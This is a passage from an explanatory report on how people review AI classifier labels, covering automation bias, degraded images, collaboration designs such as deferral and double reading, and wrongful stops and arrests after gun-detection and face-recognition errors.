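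"Unsure" never counted as a correct answer, so these responses probably pulled the accuracy of 35.9% below 50%. The figure therefore does not mean that people would have done better by tossing a coin.

Trained examiners also struggle with poor images, but they seem more aware of it. Merino and colleagues cite an experiment by Norell and colleagues in which 17 forensic experts were right on 94% to 99% of the best images and 45% to 54% of the worst. Unlike the untrained people, the experts became clearly less certain as image quality fell.

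At 10 pixels, the software still judged 95% of the pairs correctly, while people were at chance. A reviewer who overruled it would usually be mistaken. At 5 pixels both failed, so human review would have offered almost no protection. In a real search, both might fail at higher resolutions, because surveillance stills often have other faults besides low resolution and the software has to compare each one with a whole gallery.

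Managers might assume that a reviewer who catches most errors on average will also catch most of the errors on poor images. Suppose a system labels 800 sharp images and 200 poor ones:

| | Sharp images | Poor images | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Wrong labels | 16 (2%) | 40 (20%) | 56 |
| Share of wrong labels the reviewer accepts | 20% | 60% | 48% |
| Wrong labels that get through | 3 | 24 | 27 |

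A manager who tested the reviewer on a typical mix of images, four-fifths of them sharp, would expect the reviewer to accept 28% of wrong labels, or about 16 of the 56. The reviewer actually accepts 27, because the software makes most of its errors on the poor images, which the reviewer also finds hardest. Nearly nine in ten of the wrong labels the reviewer accepts are on these images, which make up a fifth of the total.

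Software and reviewers can make the same mistake on sharp photographs too, because a face search returns close lookalikes. Howard and colleagues suggest that similar facial features may cause both the software's errors and the reviewers'. An analyst who finds that the probe image and a candidate share several features, as the analyst in the Williams case did, may therefore be confirming the software's mistake.

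### Workload and rare errors

Heavy workloads make people check less. Romeo and Conti report that overloaded people focus on their other tasks and leave the automation unsupervised. They add that automation bias also occurs when people have only one task, if checking the output takes enough effort.

The best evidence that software can safely reduce the workload comes from MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial of 105,934 women, which Sánchez reviews. AI support cut the work of reading mammograms by 44%. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 with standard double reading.

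The trial also counted cancers that appeared between screenings, which would include many that were missed through errors of omission. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, so the AI group did no worse. Any automation bias in this program was too weak to cancel out the benefits. But the trial covered one program and one AI system, and did not measure how radiologists responded to individual wrong labels or how many women died of breast cancer.

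Software can also add work. In the eye-tracking study reported by AuntMinnie, readers took a median of 25 seconds on cases with no marks and 34 seconds on cases with four or more. A system with many false alarms takes time that reviewers could spend on other images.

Researchers know little about how people respond when errors are rare, because such experiments need many cases. If 1 suggestion in 100 were wrong, each radiologist would have to read 1,200 mammograms to see 12 wrong ones. Kokje and colleagues' experiment with rare mismatches relied on too few faces to settle the question.

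A system that starts out well and then gets worse may be particularly risky. Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues gave some people software whose accuracy fell from 95% to 50% and then to 5% as they worked through ordinary pairs of faces. Among people who didn't know about the changes, taking the software's suggestions into account lowered accuracy from 71% to 67%. Among those who were notified of each change, but not whether the software had become better or worse, accuracy fell only from 70% to 69%. With 20 people in each group, these results could be due to chance. They are still a reasonable warning for a school whose cameras slowly get dirty, since nobody is notified when that happens.

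### Loss of skill

People who work with a classifier every day may get worse at the task without it. Sánchez found only one direct test of this, a study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish colonoscopy centers. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Software can mark suspected growths on the screen, and in a randomized trial elsewhere it raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%.

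Budzyń and colleagues compared only colonoscopies done without the software, from the three months before the centers introduced it and the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found an adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterward. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

The doctors may have come to rely on the software to direct their attention. But the study compared two periods and was not randomized, so the patients who had colonoscopies without the software may have differed between the periods, or the season may have affected the results. Three months is also too short to show whether a loss of skill lasts, and nobody has shown the same loss in people who review faces or gun alerts.

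If the loss is real, it weakens the usual plan of giving people the cases that the software cannot handle. When a system withholds labels from poor or unfamiliar images, people would have to judge its hardest cases without the help they have grown used to. They would also have to judge every case unaided whenever the software was not working.

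## Ways of reviewing that improve decisions

Human review makes decisions more accurate only if reviewers correct more errors than they introduce. Most classifiers give far more right labels than wrong ones, so reviewers who reject even a small share of the right labels can cancel out the benefit of catching errors. Whether review helps depends largely on when reviewers see the label, which cases they review and what happens when they disagree with the software.

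### When review adds accuracy

Let *e* be the share of labels that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong labels that reviewers correct, and *o* the share of right labels that they overturn. The change in accuracy is

$$\text{gain} = e\,c - (1-e)\,o$$

Suppose 5% of labels are wrong (*e*), and reviewers correct 40% of the wrong labels (*c*) but overturn 2% of the right ones (*o*). Of 1,000 labels, they correct 20 of the 50 wrong ones and overturn 19 of the 950 right ones, for a net gain of one correct decision.

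Review removes as many errors as it introduces when *e* equals *o*/(*c* + *o*), which is 4.8% for these reviewers. If the vendor improved the software until only 4% of its labels were wrong, the same reviewers would introduce about three more errors than they removed per 1,000 labels.

In the breast-screening experiment by Sossavi and colleagues, which included 1,760 double readings, the second readers corrected 213 of 446 wrong first readings (*c* = 48%) and overturned 68 of 1,314 right ones (*o* = 5%). These counts give an accuracy gain of 8 percentage points, although the paper's separate accuracy figures for software and radiologists imply less than half as much. A quarter of the first readings were wrong. With the same *c* and *o*, review would lower accuracy if fewer than about 10% were wrong.

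Degraded images raise *e*, which gives reviewers more errors to catch. But they may also lower *c*, because reviewers can't see enough to notice the errors, and raise *o*. These figures are invented:

| Images | *e* | *c* | *o* | Change in correct decisions per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 5% | 40% | 2% | +1 |
| Poor, reviewers unaffected | 20% | 40% | 2% | +64 |
| Poor, reviewers correct fewer errors | 20% | 10% | 2% | +4 |
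| Poor, reviewers also overturn more right labels | 20% | 10% | 5% | −20 |

An agency therefore has to measure *c* and *o* on poor images separately, because an average over all images could hide a loss on the ones where the agency most wants help.

The formula counts every error equally, which suits few real uses. In the gun example, 100 of 109 alerts are false. Reviewers who reject 70% of the false alerts and 10% of the real ones greatly improve accuracy, but they dismiss about one real alert for every 78 false ones. The school has to decide whether that is acceptable, which is easier if it calculates the gain separately for false positives and false negatives.

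### Judging before seeing the label

A reviewer can record an answer before seeing the software's. In a face search, an analyst would compare the probe image with a candidate, write down a judgment, and only then see the score. The agency gets a judgment that the score did not influence, and it can later check whether analysts who changed their minds after seeing the score were right to do so.

A second opinion helps most when people and software make different mistakes. Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo (2025), in *A Comparison of Human and Machine Learning Errors in Face Recognition*, gave pairs of faces to two face matchers and to human participants. The participants rarely mistook two different people for the same person. They also found it easier to correct errors made by only one matcher than errors made by both. A reviewer may therefore be less able to spot a wrong match when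 two programs agree on it. Both matchers had learned from the same photographs, which may have made shared errors more common.

The finding that people rarely make false matches probably doesn't carry over to candidate lists, from which reviewers have often chosen a stranger.

People who answer before seeing the software's suggestion can still change their answer to match it. In one of the face-matching experiments described earlier, everyone answered first, yet software that was nearly always wrong made them less accurate on hard pairs. Answering first offers more protection if reviewers cannot replace their first answer themselves, for example if any disagreement with the software goes to another person.

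The main drawback of this arrangement is the time it takes, because the reviewer has to do the whole task without help. It also doesn't suit gun alerts, since the alert reveals what the software found. A school could show guards the flagged image among ordinary ones and ask what the person is holding, but this would take extra seconds in an emergency.

### Combining independent judgments

Instead of letting one side overrule the other, an agency can average a person's judgment with the software's. Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the power of partnership*, tested this with 84 pairs of faces and 73 people, including 27 forensic face examiners and 32 students. Each person rated every pair from 1 (sure they are the same person) to 5 (sure they are different people). A face matcher measured the distance *s* between the two faces, and the researchers converted it to the human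 scale:

$$\hat{s} = \frac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}\,(h_{\max} - h_{\min}) + h_{\min}$$

Here *h* stands for the human ratings. If distances run from 0.4 to 1.4, a distance of 0.65 becomes a rating of 2. If the person rated the pair 4, the combined rating is 3.

They measured accuracy with the AUROC (which they call AUC). Here it shows how well the ratings separate same-person pairs from different-person pairs, and 0.5 again means chance. The matcher scored 0.947, better than most of the people.

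Averaging helped more when the partners' accuracies were closer. Phillips and colleagues call this the proximal accuracy rule, and it held for pairs of people as well as for people working with the matcher. A person could be less accurate than the matcher by up to about 0.092 and still improve the result, so someone who scored 0.855 alone could help.

| Arrangement | Average AUC | Lowest AUC |
|---|---|---|
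| Matcher alone | 0.947 | 0.947 |
| Matcher averaged with every person | 0.962 | 0.874 |
| Matcher averaged only with people within 0.092 of it | 0.969 | 0.947 |

In the last row, the researchers used the matcher's answer alone whenever a person fell outside the limit. When they averaged it with each person's answer regardless of the limit, about a quarter of the partnerships did worse than the matcher by itself. In a second test, with 184 people and 20 harder pairs, averaging with each person's answer gave a mean of 0.944, below the matcher's 0.958.

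Phillips and colleagues chose the limit using the same people and photographs they then used to measure the benefit, so the advantage of selecting partners is probably somewhat overstated. The limit also differed between the tests (0.188 in the second), so an agency can't adopt either number. The matchers are also old, and as software improves, fewer people will be close enough to its accuracy to help.

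Two people can also do well together without software. The best possible pairing of the 73 participants averaged 0.973, compared with 0.946 for random pairing. An agency that wants the benefit of the best pairing has to test its staff first and pay two people for every case.

When images are poor, combining a person's answers with the software's can stop being useful. In the experiment by Merino and colleagues, untrained people did no better than chance when images had 10 pixels between the eyes, while the software was right 95% of the time. Averaging their answers would probably have been less accurate than using the software alone. An agency would need to test both its staff and its software at each level of image quality before deciding whether to combine their answers.

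### Sending only uncertain cases to people

In another arrangement, the software decides the cases it is confident about and people decide the rest. Two large experiments support this approach, although neither used degraded images.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023, revised 2025), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues recruited 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays. Depending on the case, the radiologists also saw the software's estimated probability of disease, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The researchers compared the radiologists' answers with the average opinion of five chest specialists.

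The software was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their performance on average. The predictions improved their performance when the software gave disease a low probability and worsened it when the probability was intermediate. Seeing the clinical history, which the software did not have, brought the radiologists' assessments 4% closer to the specialists' standard.

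The radiologists made two mistakes in combining the evidence. First, they gave the software's information too little weight (0.26, where 1 is ideal, compared with 0.87 for their own judgment). Second, they treated the software's prediction as independent of their own judgment, although both were based largely on the same X-ray. If a shadow looks like pneumonia to both the radiologist and the software, the software's agreement is weaker evidence of pneumonia than an unrelated sign would be.

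These results are compatible with the experiments on automation bias, in which radiologists accepted wrong suggestions. People can move toward all of a system's predictions and still move too little toward correct predictions made with high confidence, and too much toward those made with low confidence.

Agarwal and colleagues calculated that the best policy would give most cases either to the software alone or to a radiologist working without it. Radiologists took 2.8 minutes on average to read a patient's images, at a cost of about $10, and seeing the software's predictions slowed them by about 4%. Under that policy, for one common finding, the software should decide nearly every case if missing the disease costs society less than $100. If the cost is much higher, radiologists should take part in about half the cases and decide most of those without seeing the prediction.

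Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky later tested such a policy directly in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026). People judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, supplied a calibrated probability for each statement.

Let *x* be the stated probability that a statement is true, and *V(x)* the share of such statements that people judge correctly when they see *x*. The software alone would be right with probability *x* if it answered "true" and 1 − *x* if it answered "false", so it should decide whenever

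$$\max(x,\ 1-x) > V(x)$$

In a first round with 1,501 people, this was the case whenever *x* was below 33% or above 69%. When *x* was 50%, people were right 62% of the time and the software could only guess. The second round compared several policies:

| Who decides | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People, without AI | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People, who see the AI's probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
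| AI, for every statement | 73.3% | None |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its help | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI when confident, otherwise people who see its probability | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

The last policy did best and took less than half as much human time as showing people every prediction. Most of the benefit came from dividing the work. Showing people the uncertain predictions added only 0.2 points, which could be due to chance. When a person has to make every decision, showing the prediction was clearly better than hiding it. A signal with only three levels worked about as well as the exact probability.

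People again underused the software, but unlike the radiologists, they did so because they trusted their own judgment too much. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Correcting this overconfidence would have raised their accuracy by an estimated 1.7 points, while correcting their underuse of the software's information would have added 0.1. People also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the software rated it certain to be true than when the software gave it a 50% chance of being true.

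Agarwal and colleagues then estimated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, with access to web search. The model alone was right 86.4% of the time. The best policy would still send people 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, but would raise accuracy only to 86.7%. Giving people the final say on every statement would lower it to 83.0%. These are predictions, since nobody tested people with the newer model. If they are right, human review of every case reduces accuracy more as the software improves.

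### When the software is confidently wrong

This policy is risky with degraded images because it relies on calibrated confidence. The fact-checking experiment calibrated GPT-4o on the same collection of statements it used in the test. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a designer can recalibrate a system as its data slowly change. But a school camera can go from daylight to darkness within an hour. The radiology experiment excluded poor-quality images.

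Suppose a classifier gives 1,000 labels at 95% confidence, and the policy is to accept them all without review. If the images are sharp and the confidence is calibrated, 50 labels are wrong. If the images are dark and only 60% of the labels are right, 400 are wrong. Reviewers who were right 70% of the time on dark images would reduce the errors to 300, but they never see these cases because the classifier's confidence is high.

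In Ferdous's test of darkened food photographs, a small model's accuracy fell to 22% while its average confidence was 87%. A rule that skipped human review for every answer with confidence above 69% would probably have accepted most of the wrong ones.

A safer version runs an image-quality check first, so a poor image never gets an automatic decision, however confident the classifier is. The screen should also hide the classifier's confidence for these images, because a reviewer who sees "95%" might accept a label they would otherwise have doubted.

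Some confident errors will still pass the quality check, so people should also review a random sample of the automated decisions. A sample of 50 labels at 95% confidence should contain two or three errors if 95% of such labels are right, but about 20 if only 60% are. A small sample can therefore reveal a serious problem quickly, as long as the checker can find out the right answers. If the classifier labeled a dark video frame, for example, looking at the frame again may not be enough, and the checker may need footage from another camera or a report from someone who was there.

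The experiment also counted both kinds of error equally. A police force could let software discard high-confidence non-matches and still require a person to examine every match, because a wrongful arrest does so much harm. Gun detection already works this way, since people see only the alerts.

### Second readers and arbitration

In ordinary double reading of mammograms, two radiologists usually judge the images independently, and a third person or a discussion settles disagreements (arbitration). Double reading helps less when the two readers often make the same mistakes.

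Suppose software is wrong in 5% of cases and a reviewer in 10%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.5% of cases, and they disagree in 14%. An arbitrator who settles 90% of the disagreements correctly reduces the total error rate to 1.9%.

Poor images can make the software and the second opinion wrong on the same cases. If both are wrong in 3% of cases, they disagree in only 9%, and the same arbitrator reduces the total error rate to 3.9%. If the arbitrator also struggles with these images and is right only 75% of the time, the total is 5.25%, slightly worse than the software alone. The agency would have paid for a second opinion on every case and a third on one case in 11 without reducing errors.

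Replacing a human reader with software can also create more disagreements to settle. In the experiment by Sossavi and colleagues, the second reader agreed with a radiologist's first reading 93% of the time and with the software's 80% of the time. If every disagreement had gone to arbitration, about 200 cases per 1,000 would have needed it with software, compared with 70 with a radiologist. These numbers would differ in a normal screening population, which has far fewer cancers than this sample.

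In this experiment, the second readers saw the first reader's marks and made the final decision. On balance, they detected seven more cancers than the first readers and raised 138 fewer false alarms. Telling them whether the first reader was software or a person raised the odds of a correct final decision by about 40%. Disclosing the source of an opinion takes almost no effort, so agencies have little reason to hide it.

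### Evidence from breast-screening programs

Breast screening offers the best evidence from daily practice. In MASAI, the Swedish trial described earlier, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. This reduced the reading work and detected more cancers than standard double reading, with almost the same rate of false positives (1.5%, compared with 1.4%).

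The MASAI trial used the software's score to decide which mammograms got a second human reader. A radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial supports concentrating human effort on suspicious cases, but it did not test leaving high-confidence cases entirely to software.

ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study published in 2023, compared several combinations of readers on the same 55,581 women. Two radiologists and the software each assessed every mammogram, and any case that at least one of them flagged went to a discussion. One radiologist plus software would have detected 261 cancers, two radiologists 250, and the software alone 246. All three together detected 269. Adding a second radiologist to one radiologist plus software therefore found eight more cancers but required more than 55,000 extra readings.

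In PRAIM, a German study published in 2025, one function of the software was to alert radiologists to look again when they had judged a mammogram normal but the software had rated it highly suspicious. These alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses. With the software, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women. The study covered 463,094 women but was not randomized. Radiologists chose when to use the software, and their choices may explain part of the difference.

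The safety net is a practical way to get a human judgment first, since most cases need no second look. But it catches only misses, so a program would need another check for false alarms. These studies also provide little evidence about badly degraded images. Radiographers take mammograms with standard equipment and can repeat a poor one, but police cannot retake footage of a theft.

### Warnings and forced reflection

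Warnings take little effort to add, and they can reduce the number of wrong labels people accept when the evidence is easy to see. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked people to diagnose an invented disease from pictures of dark and light cells. The correct answer depended on which color was more common. A simulated AI suggested an answer for each of 60 pictures and was wrong on 10, all with the same 40/60 mix of colors.

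In the first experiment, 175 students received different information about the AI beforehand:

| Information | Wrong suggestions accepted | Errors on similar pictures after the AI was gone |
|---|---|---|
| "20% of the recommendations" are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| "80% of the recommendations" are correct | 20% | 13% |
| None | 29% | 19% |

Only the difference between the first and last groups was statistically significant, and only in the second half of the pictures with AI suggestions. The warning did not appear to make people reject correct suggestions more often. In the gain formula, *c* rose from 71% to 87% and *o* hardly changed.

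A second experiment with 198 people tested a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes. People who saw the warning accepted about 17% of the AI's wrong suggestions, while those who did not see it accepted about 30%. Once the AI's help ended, the warned group also repeated its mistake about half as often. In a third experiment, however, people who had both the AI's help and a warning still made more errors than people who worked without the AI.

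These experiments were short, and the participants could check each suggestion by comparing two colors. A warning is unlikely to help as much when the image is too blurred for a reviewer to tell whether the suggestion is right. The clinicians mentioned earlier who followed wrong advice on chest X-rays had also been warned. Guards who see the same warning every day may stop reading it.

Some designers want people to reflect before they accept a label. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) proposes "reflection machines", which prompt users to think about a decision, and "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt the system's output. The proposal rests on a philosophical argument, so its effect on accuracy still needs to be tested.

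Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish between people who follow a system without looking at contrary evidence and people who have seen that evidence and follow the system anyway. A prompt to look again should help the first group more. The second group may need a reason to trust their own judgment, or permission to disagree without justifying it to a manager.

In a face search, a form could require the analyst to list differences between the two faces as well as similarities. The analyst in the Williams case noted features the two men shared, and listing differences might have prompted more doubt. The form would add time to each case, and analysts under pressure might fill it in with stock phrases. An agency should try the form on cases with known answers before making it compulsory.

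### Training, feedback and planted test cases

A short introduction to a system does not seem to be enough for people to use it well. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, the radiologists read about the software's accuracy, saw 50 example cases with its output and had to answer questions correctly before they started. About 60% had used AI at work. They still combined its predictions poorly with their own judgments, and paying some of them for accuracy made no significant difference.

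Training should address the mistake that the reviewers make. The radiologists gave the software too little weight, while the amateur fact-checkers overrated their own judgment. Telling both groups to be more skeptical of AI could make their decisions worse. Practice with poor images might be more useful if reviewers learned to recognize when they cannot see enough to answer, as the forensic experts in the study cited by Merino and colleagues seemed to do.

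Feedback also has limits. The fact-checkers learned the right answer after every statement, which few police officers or guards do. Over 30 or 40 statements they got faster, but their accuracy barely changed and they remained overconfident. Months of feedback might work better, but neither experiment lasted long enough to test this.

Planted test cases are more clearly useful for measuring review. The agency adds images with known answers to the normal work and deliberately mislabels some of them. Reviewers know that tests occur but not which cases are tests. The agency can estimate *c* and *o* directly from the results. Airport security has long used a similar method, in which software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of bags.

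If reviewers correct 40 of 100 planted wrong labels, the true value of *c* is probably between 30% and 50%. If only 1 in 100 real labels is wrong, reviewers would have to handle about 10,000 ordinary cases to see 100 wrong labels. Measuring *o*, the share of right labels that reviewers overturn, takes more planted cases because reviewers rarely make this mistake. With 400 correctly labeled cases, an agency would expect reviewers to overturn about 8 if *o* were 2% and 20 if it were 5%.

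The planted images should have the same blur, darkness and compression as real ones, and include enough poor-quality images to measure reviewers' accuracy on those separately. The planted wrong matches should also be hard to spot for the same reasons as the software's real errors. If they look nothing like the probe image, the agency will overestimate how many real errors its reviewers catch.

Frequent tests may make reviewers more alert, but they also take time from real cases and can make reviewers hesitate. For example, guards who know that most gun images are tests may hesitate over a real one. A school should run the tests on a separate training screen or make sure a planted alert can never reach the police. The separate screen is safer, but guards will know they are being tested and may do better than on an ordinary night.

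## How wrong labels led to armed stops and arrests

In October 2025, police in Maryland drew guns on teenagers because software had labeled a bag of chips as a gun. Elsewhere in the United States, police have arrested people because face recognition software matched them to someone else's picture. In most of these cases, someone had information that contradicted the label before the police acted. Official findings establish part of what happened. Much of the rest is alleged in lawsuits, and the courts have not decided whether it is true.

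### A canceled alert at Kenwood High School

On October 20, 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was eating chips with three friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County while they waited for a ride home after football practice. Omnilert's software flagged a possible gun in footage of him from a school camera. The table combines Baltimore County Public Schools' timeline with findings by Maryland's inspector general for education, as reported by The Banner.

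| Time | What happened | What the people acting knew |
|---|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sent an alert, which reached 15 people: 5 in the school system and 10 in the police department | The software had flagged a possible gun |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police department representative reviewed the alert and canceled it | There was no threat |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reported the alert to the school resource officer (a police officer assigned to the school), who called the local precinct because it was after hours | The principal had seen the alert but not the cancellation |
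| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrived | The police had a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

In the school system's own review, three people recognized the mistake within two minutes, 11 minutes before the principal reported the alert and 17 minutes before the police arrived. One of the three represented the police department, so the department had the right information well before the precinct sent anyone, but the officers who went to the school did not have it.

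The principal had opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge Allen's hand. The inspector general found that zooming in on a phone could make someone miss the cancellation message. The principal told investigators that she noticed the message only after watching the video, trying to contact safety staff and speaking with police, who by then had cleared the school grounds.

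School officials say administrators are expected to work directly with the central safety office in such cases. The principal tried to reach safety staff at some point, so a rule like this also depends on safety staff answering when called.

The warning became more definite as people passed it on. The software had flagged an object that resembled a gun, but the officers were responding to a description of a person with a weapon. That description left out the reviewers' decision that there was no threat.

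In *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*, Simpson (2026) summarizes the students' account of the stop. Eight officers arrived in at least six cars, several with guns drawn. They ordered all four teenagers to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. One officer said, "It's the Omnilert." Another told the students, "thanks for not running away, that would have been a real problem."

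The students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials on November 17, 2026. The students allege that Omnilert's reviewers missed the error and forwarded the alert, according to *Omnilert Litigation*, a page published by their lawyers at the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law. They also allege that the principal sent the resource officer a screenshot of the original alert without checking whether it was still active, and that the officer forwarded it to the police.

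Omnilert has maintained that its system worked as designed, by detecting a possible threat and passing it to people for review. Whether the company's reviewers failed depends partly on their instructions. If they are supposed to forward any image in which they can't rule out a gun, an unclear image of a hand holding an object may have qualified. In that case, the school's staff should know that a forwarded alert doesn't mean the reviewers have confirmed a gun.

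According to Matthews, the students also allege that the software gave a 90% probability that a gun was present. It isn't clear who saw this number. So few of the county's alerts required a call to the police that the number isn't a reliable estimate of the chance of a gun.

The inspector general attributed the false alarm to the position and angle of Allen's hand, the object in it and the object's reflective properties, while a company spokesperson pointed to the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image. The alert came after sunset, so poor light may well have contributed, but nobody has published a test that would show how much. When police showed Allen the image, he disagreed that the bag looked like a gun.

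The inspector general also concluded that the software "did not show any bias", because it analyzes objects and does not consider race or gender. But software that receives no information about race can still make more mistakes with some groups, for example if a dark object stands out less against darker skin. Investigators would have to compare false alarm rates between groups to find out whether this software does. Allen's grandfather asked whether the principal would have reported the alert if the students had been white, which investigators could not learn by testing the software.

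### Getting a cancellation to the police

The inspector general recommended training executive staff and police twice a year, reviewing how many people receive alerts, and having staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees an alert in the same format. The school system accepted the recommendations and said it had already retrained all administrators and its police partners in November 2025. The police department promised to remind resource officers of its after-hours procedures.

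Training may help, but it is a weak safeguard by itself. School officials told investigators that administrators had received in-person training before the system went live, but the inspector general could not confirm this because the school system provided no attendance logs. Even a well-trained principal could miss a message that an enlarged image has pushed off the screen.

The Lawyers' Committee proposes that cancellations go automatically into the police dispatch system. Dispatchers would check an alert's status before sending officers, and would tell the officers that the call began with an AI alert. At Kenwood, the status check could have caught the error even after the principal and the resource officer had acted on the original alert. The check should take only seconds if the status is already on the dispatcher's screen.

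A simpler addition would be to print "CANCELED" across the image and video. Anyone who opened the link later, or took a screenshot, would see the correction and the picture together. Neither change has been tested in a school.

The Lawyers' Committee also wants designated reviewers to agree before anyone overrides a cancellation. This would be dangerous if it delayed a principal who could see a real gun. The reviewers might have canceled the alert by mistake, or the weapon might have been out of view in the image they checked. The rule should apply only when a report is based solely on the alert, and anyone who sees a gun directly should call the police at once.

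### Real guns, missed guns and a failed trial

Gun detectors can find real weapons. Carder (2026) reports in *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* that a system in one school district identified six real firearms. A Baltimore County councilman said in a public statement that the school system and police had shown him examples of Omnilert helping to prevent bad outcomes, but the statement doesn't describe them.

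The six detections are worth taking seriously because a camera can raise an alarm before anyone fires or calls for help. But to judge the system, a school would also need to know how many guns it missed, how many false alarms it raised and whether staff would have found the six guns anyway. Matthews reports that Baltimore County allocated $560,000 a year for Omnilert's monitoring service, or about $5.09 per student. Preventing one shooting would justify that price, but the staff time and the risk of armed stops like the one at Kenwood also count against the system.

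A detector can also fail to raise an alert. In January 2025, a student at Antioch High School in Nashville killed 16-year-old Josselin Corea Escalante and then himself. The school's Omnilert system was running that day but gave no alert before the shooting began, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Legal Brief*. Omnilert has said the gunman was not close enough to the cameras for an accurate reading. An injured student sued the company and its installer in May 2026, alleging that Omnilert had not adequately disclosed limits related to camera placement, lighting and distance.

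Lowering the threshold might catch more guns that are far from the camera, but also cause more false alarms. If a gun covers only a few pixels, even a very low threshold may not help, and the school would need another camera.

According to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026), Hempfield Area High School found during a trial that its detector often mistook binders, metal water bottles and battery packs for weapons, and switched it off. The system, CurvePoint's Wi-AI, looks for concealed weapons using Wi-Fi signals instead of cameras. Sensors near the entrances measure how people and the things they carry change the path of radio waves.

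The school had hoped for 95% accuracy, and its superintendent said the system was "not near 95%". Even 95% accuracy might have been too low. If 2,000 students walked in each morning and 5% of them set off a false alarm, staff would have to check about 100 students a day.

CurvePoint's chief executive blamed "environmental challenges" and said that the school had been a test site, not an operational deployment. The school will get its money back and still has its older walk-through detector. A trial is a good way to find false alarms before the police respond to them. It is much less useful for measuring how often the system misses weapons, unless the school stages tests with weapons.

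### Robert Williams: from ninth place to the only suspect

The face search that led to Robert Williams's arrest in Detroit, described earlier, produced warning signs. One of the two face recognition engines rated eight other images as better matches for the thief than Williams's expired license photograph. The other engine returned no photograph of him.

Merino and colleagues note that the Michigan State Police analyst seems to have relied more on the engine that returned Williams, made by Rank One Computing, than on the one made by NEC. The Rank One version dated from about 2018 and the NEC version from 2011. Preferring the newer software was reasonable, but it had missed Williams's current license photograph, which should have raised more doubt about the match.

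Under guidelines from the Major Cities Chiefs Association, an organization of police chiefs, an expert should first judge whether the image is good enough to search with, and then compare it in detail with the candidates. In the Williams case, the search went ahead despite the poor image. The analyst did compare the faces, but some shared features are to be expected when software has picked the most similar faces from 49 million images.

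The analyst's choice was only an investigative lead. Detroit police then put Williams's photograph in a lineup and showed it to a security contractor for the store, who picked him. She had watched the surveillance video but had not witnessed the theft. The theft happened in October 2018 and police arrested Williams in January 2020, so they had more than a year to look for other evidence, such as where he had been on the day of the theft.

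The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2024), which sets out Williams's side of the case, states that officers obtained an arrest warrant without telling the magistrate about important weaknesses in the investigation or how they had used face recognition. They arrested Williams on his front lawn, in front of his wife and children, and he spent about 30 hours in jail. The complaint also states that officers later admitted that "the computer got it wrong". This puts too much blame on the software, which had returned 486 candidate images that people then narrowed down to one man.

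Detroit settled the lawsuit in June 2024 and agreed to new rules:

- Police may not arrest someone solely because of a face recognition result, or because of a photo lineup that directly follows one.
- They may not hold a lineup based on a face recognition lead unless independent and reliable evidence also links the person to the crime.
- Officers must receive training on the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of color.
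- The department must audit its cases since 2017 in which it used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

The rule on lineups addresses the main failure in the Williams case. A ban on arrests based "solely" on face recognition would not have been enough, because the police could have cited the contractor's choice as additional evidence.

### Angela Lipps: nearly six months in jail

In April and May 2025, a woman used a fake US Army ID to withdraw tens of thousands of dollars from banks around Fargo, North Dakota. Face recognition software returned Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother in Tennessee, as a possible match. According to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026), prosecutors charged her with eight felonies. US marshals arrested her at gunpoint in July while she was looking after four young children.

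Reports differ on how long she was in jail. *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest* (Ratanpal, 2026) gives six months, while TechSpot gives both six months and 108 days. The 108 days cover only her time in a Tennessee jail before officers took her to North Dakota. She was arrested in July and released on Christmas Eve, so the total was between 146 and 176 days, depending on the date of her arrest, which is less than six months.

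Her lawyer secured her release with bank records that placed her in Tennessee, more than 1,200 miles away, at the time of the thefts. Investigators could have looked for such records before arresting her. By the time she got out, she had lost her home, her car and her dog because she could not pay her bills from jail.

Lipps sued the city and Detective Lucas Heck in September 2026. She alleges that Heck knew she lived in Tennessee, had never visited North Dakota and did not match the physical description of the woman on the video. She also alleges that he knew of no unexplained money linking her to the thefts. If a court accepts these claims, Heck already had evidence against the match and also failed to look for corroboration.

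She also alleges that Heck did not disclose that the search had used the photograph on the fake ID rather than an image from the surveillance video. Such a search leaves open whether the photograph showed Lipps and whether the person in it was the person at the bank. A criminal can put someone else's picture on a fake ID, so even a correct match could lead the police to an innocent person.

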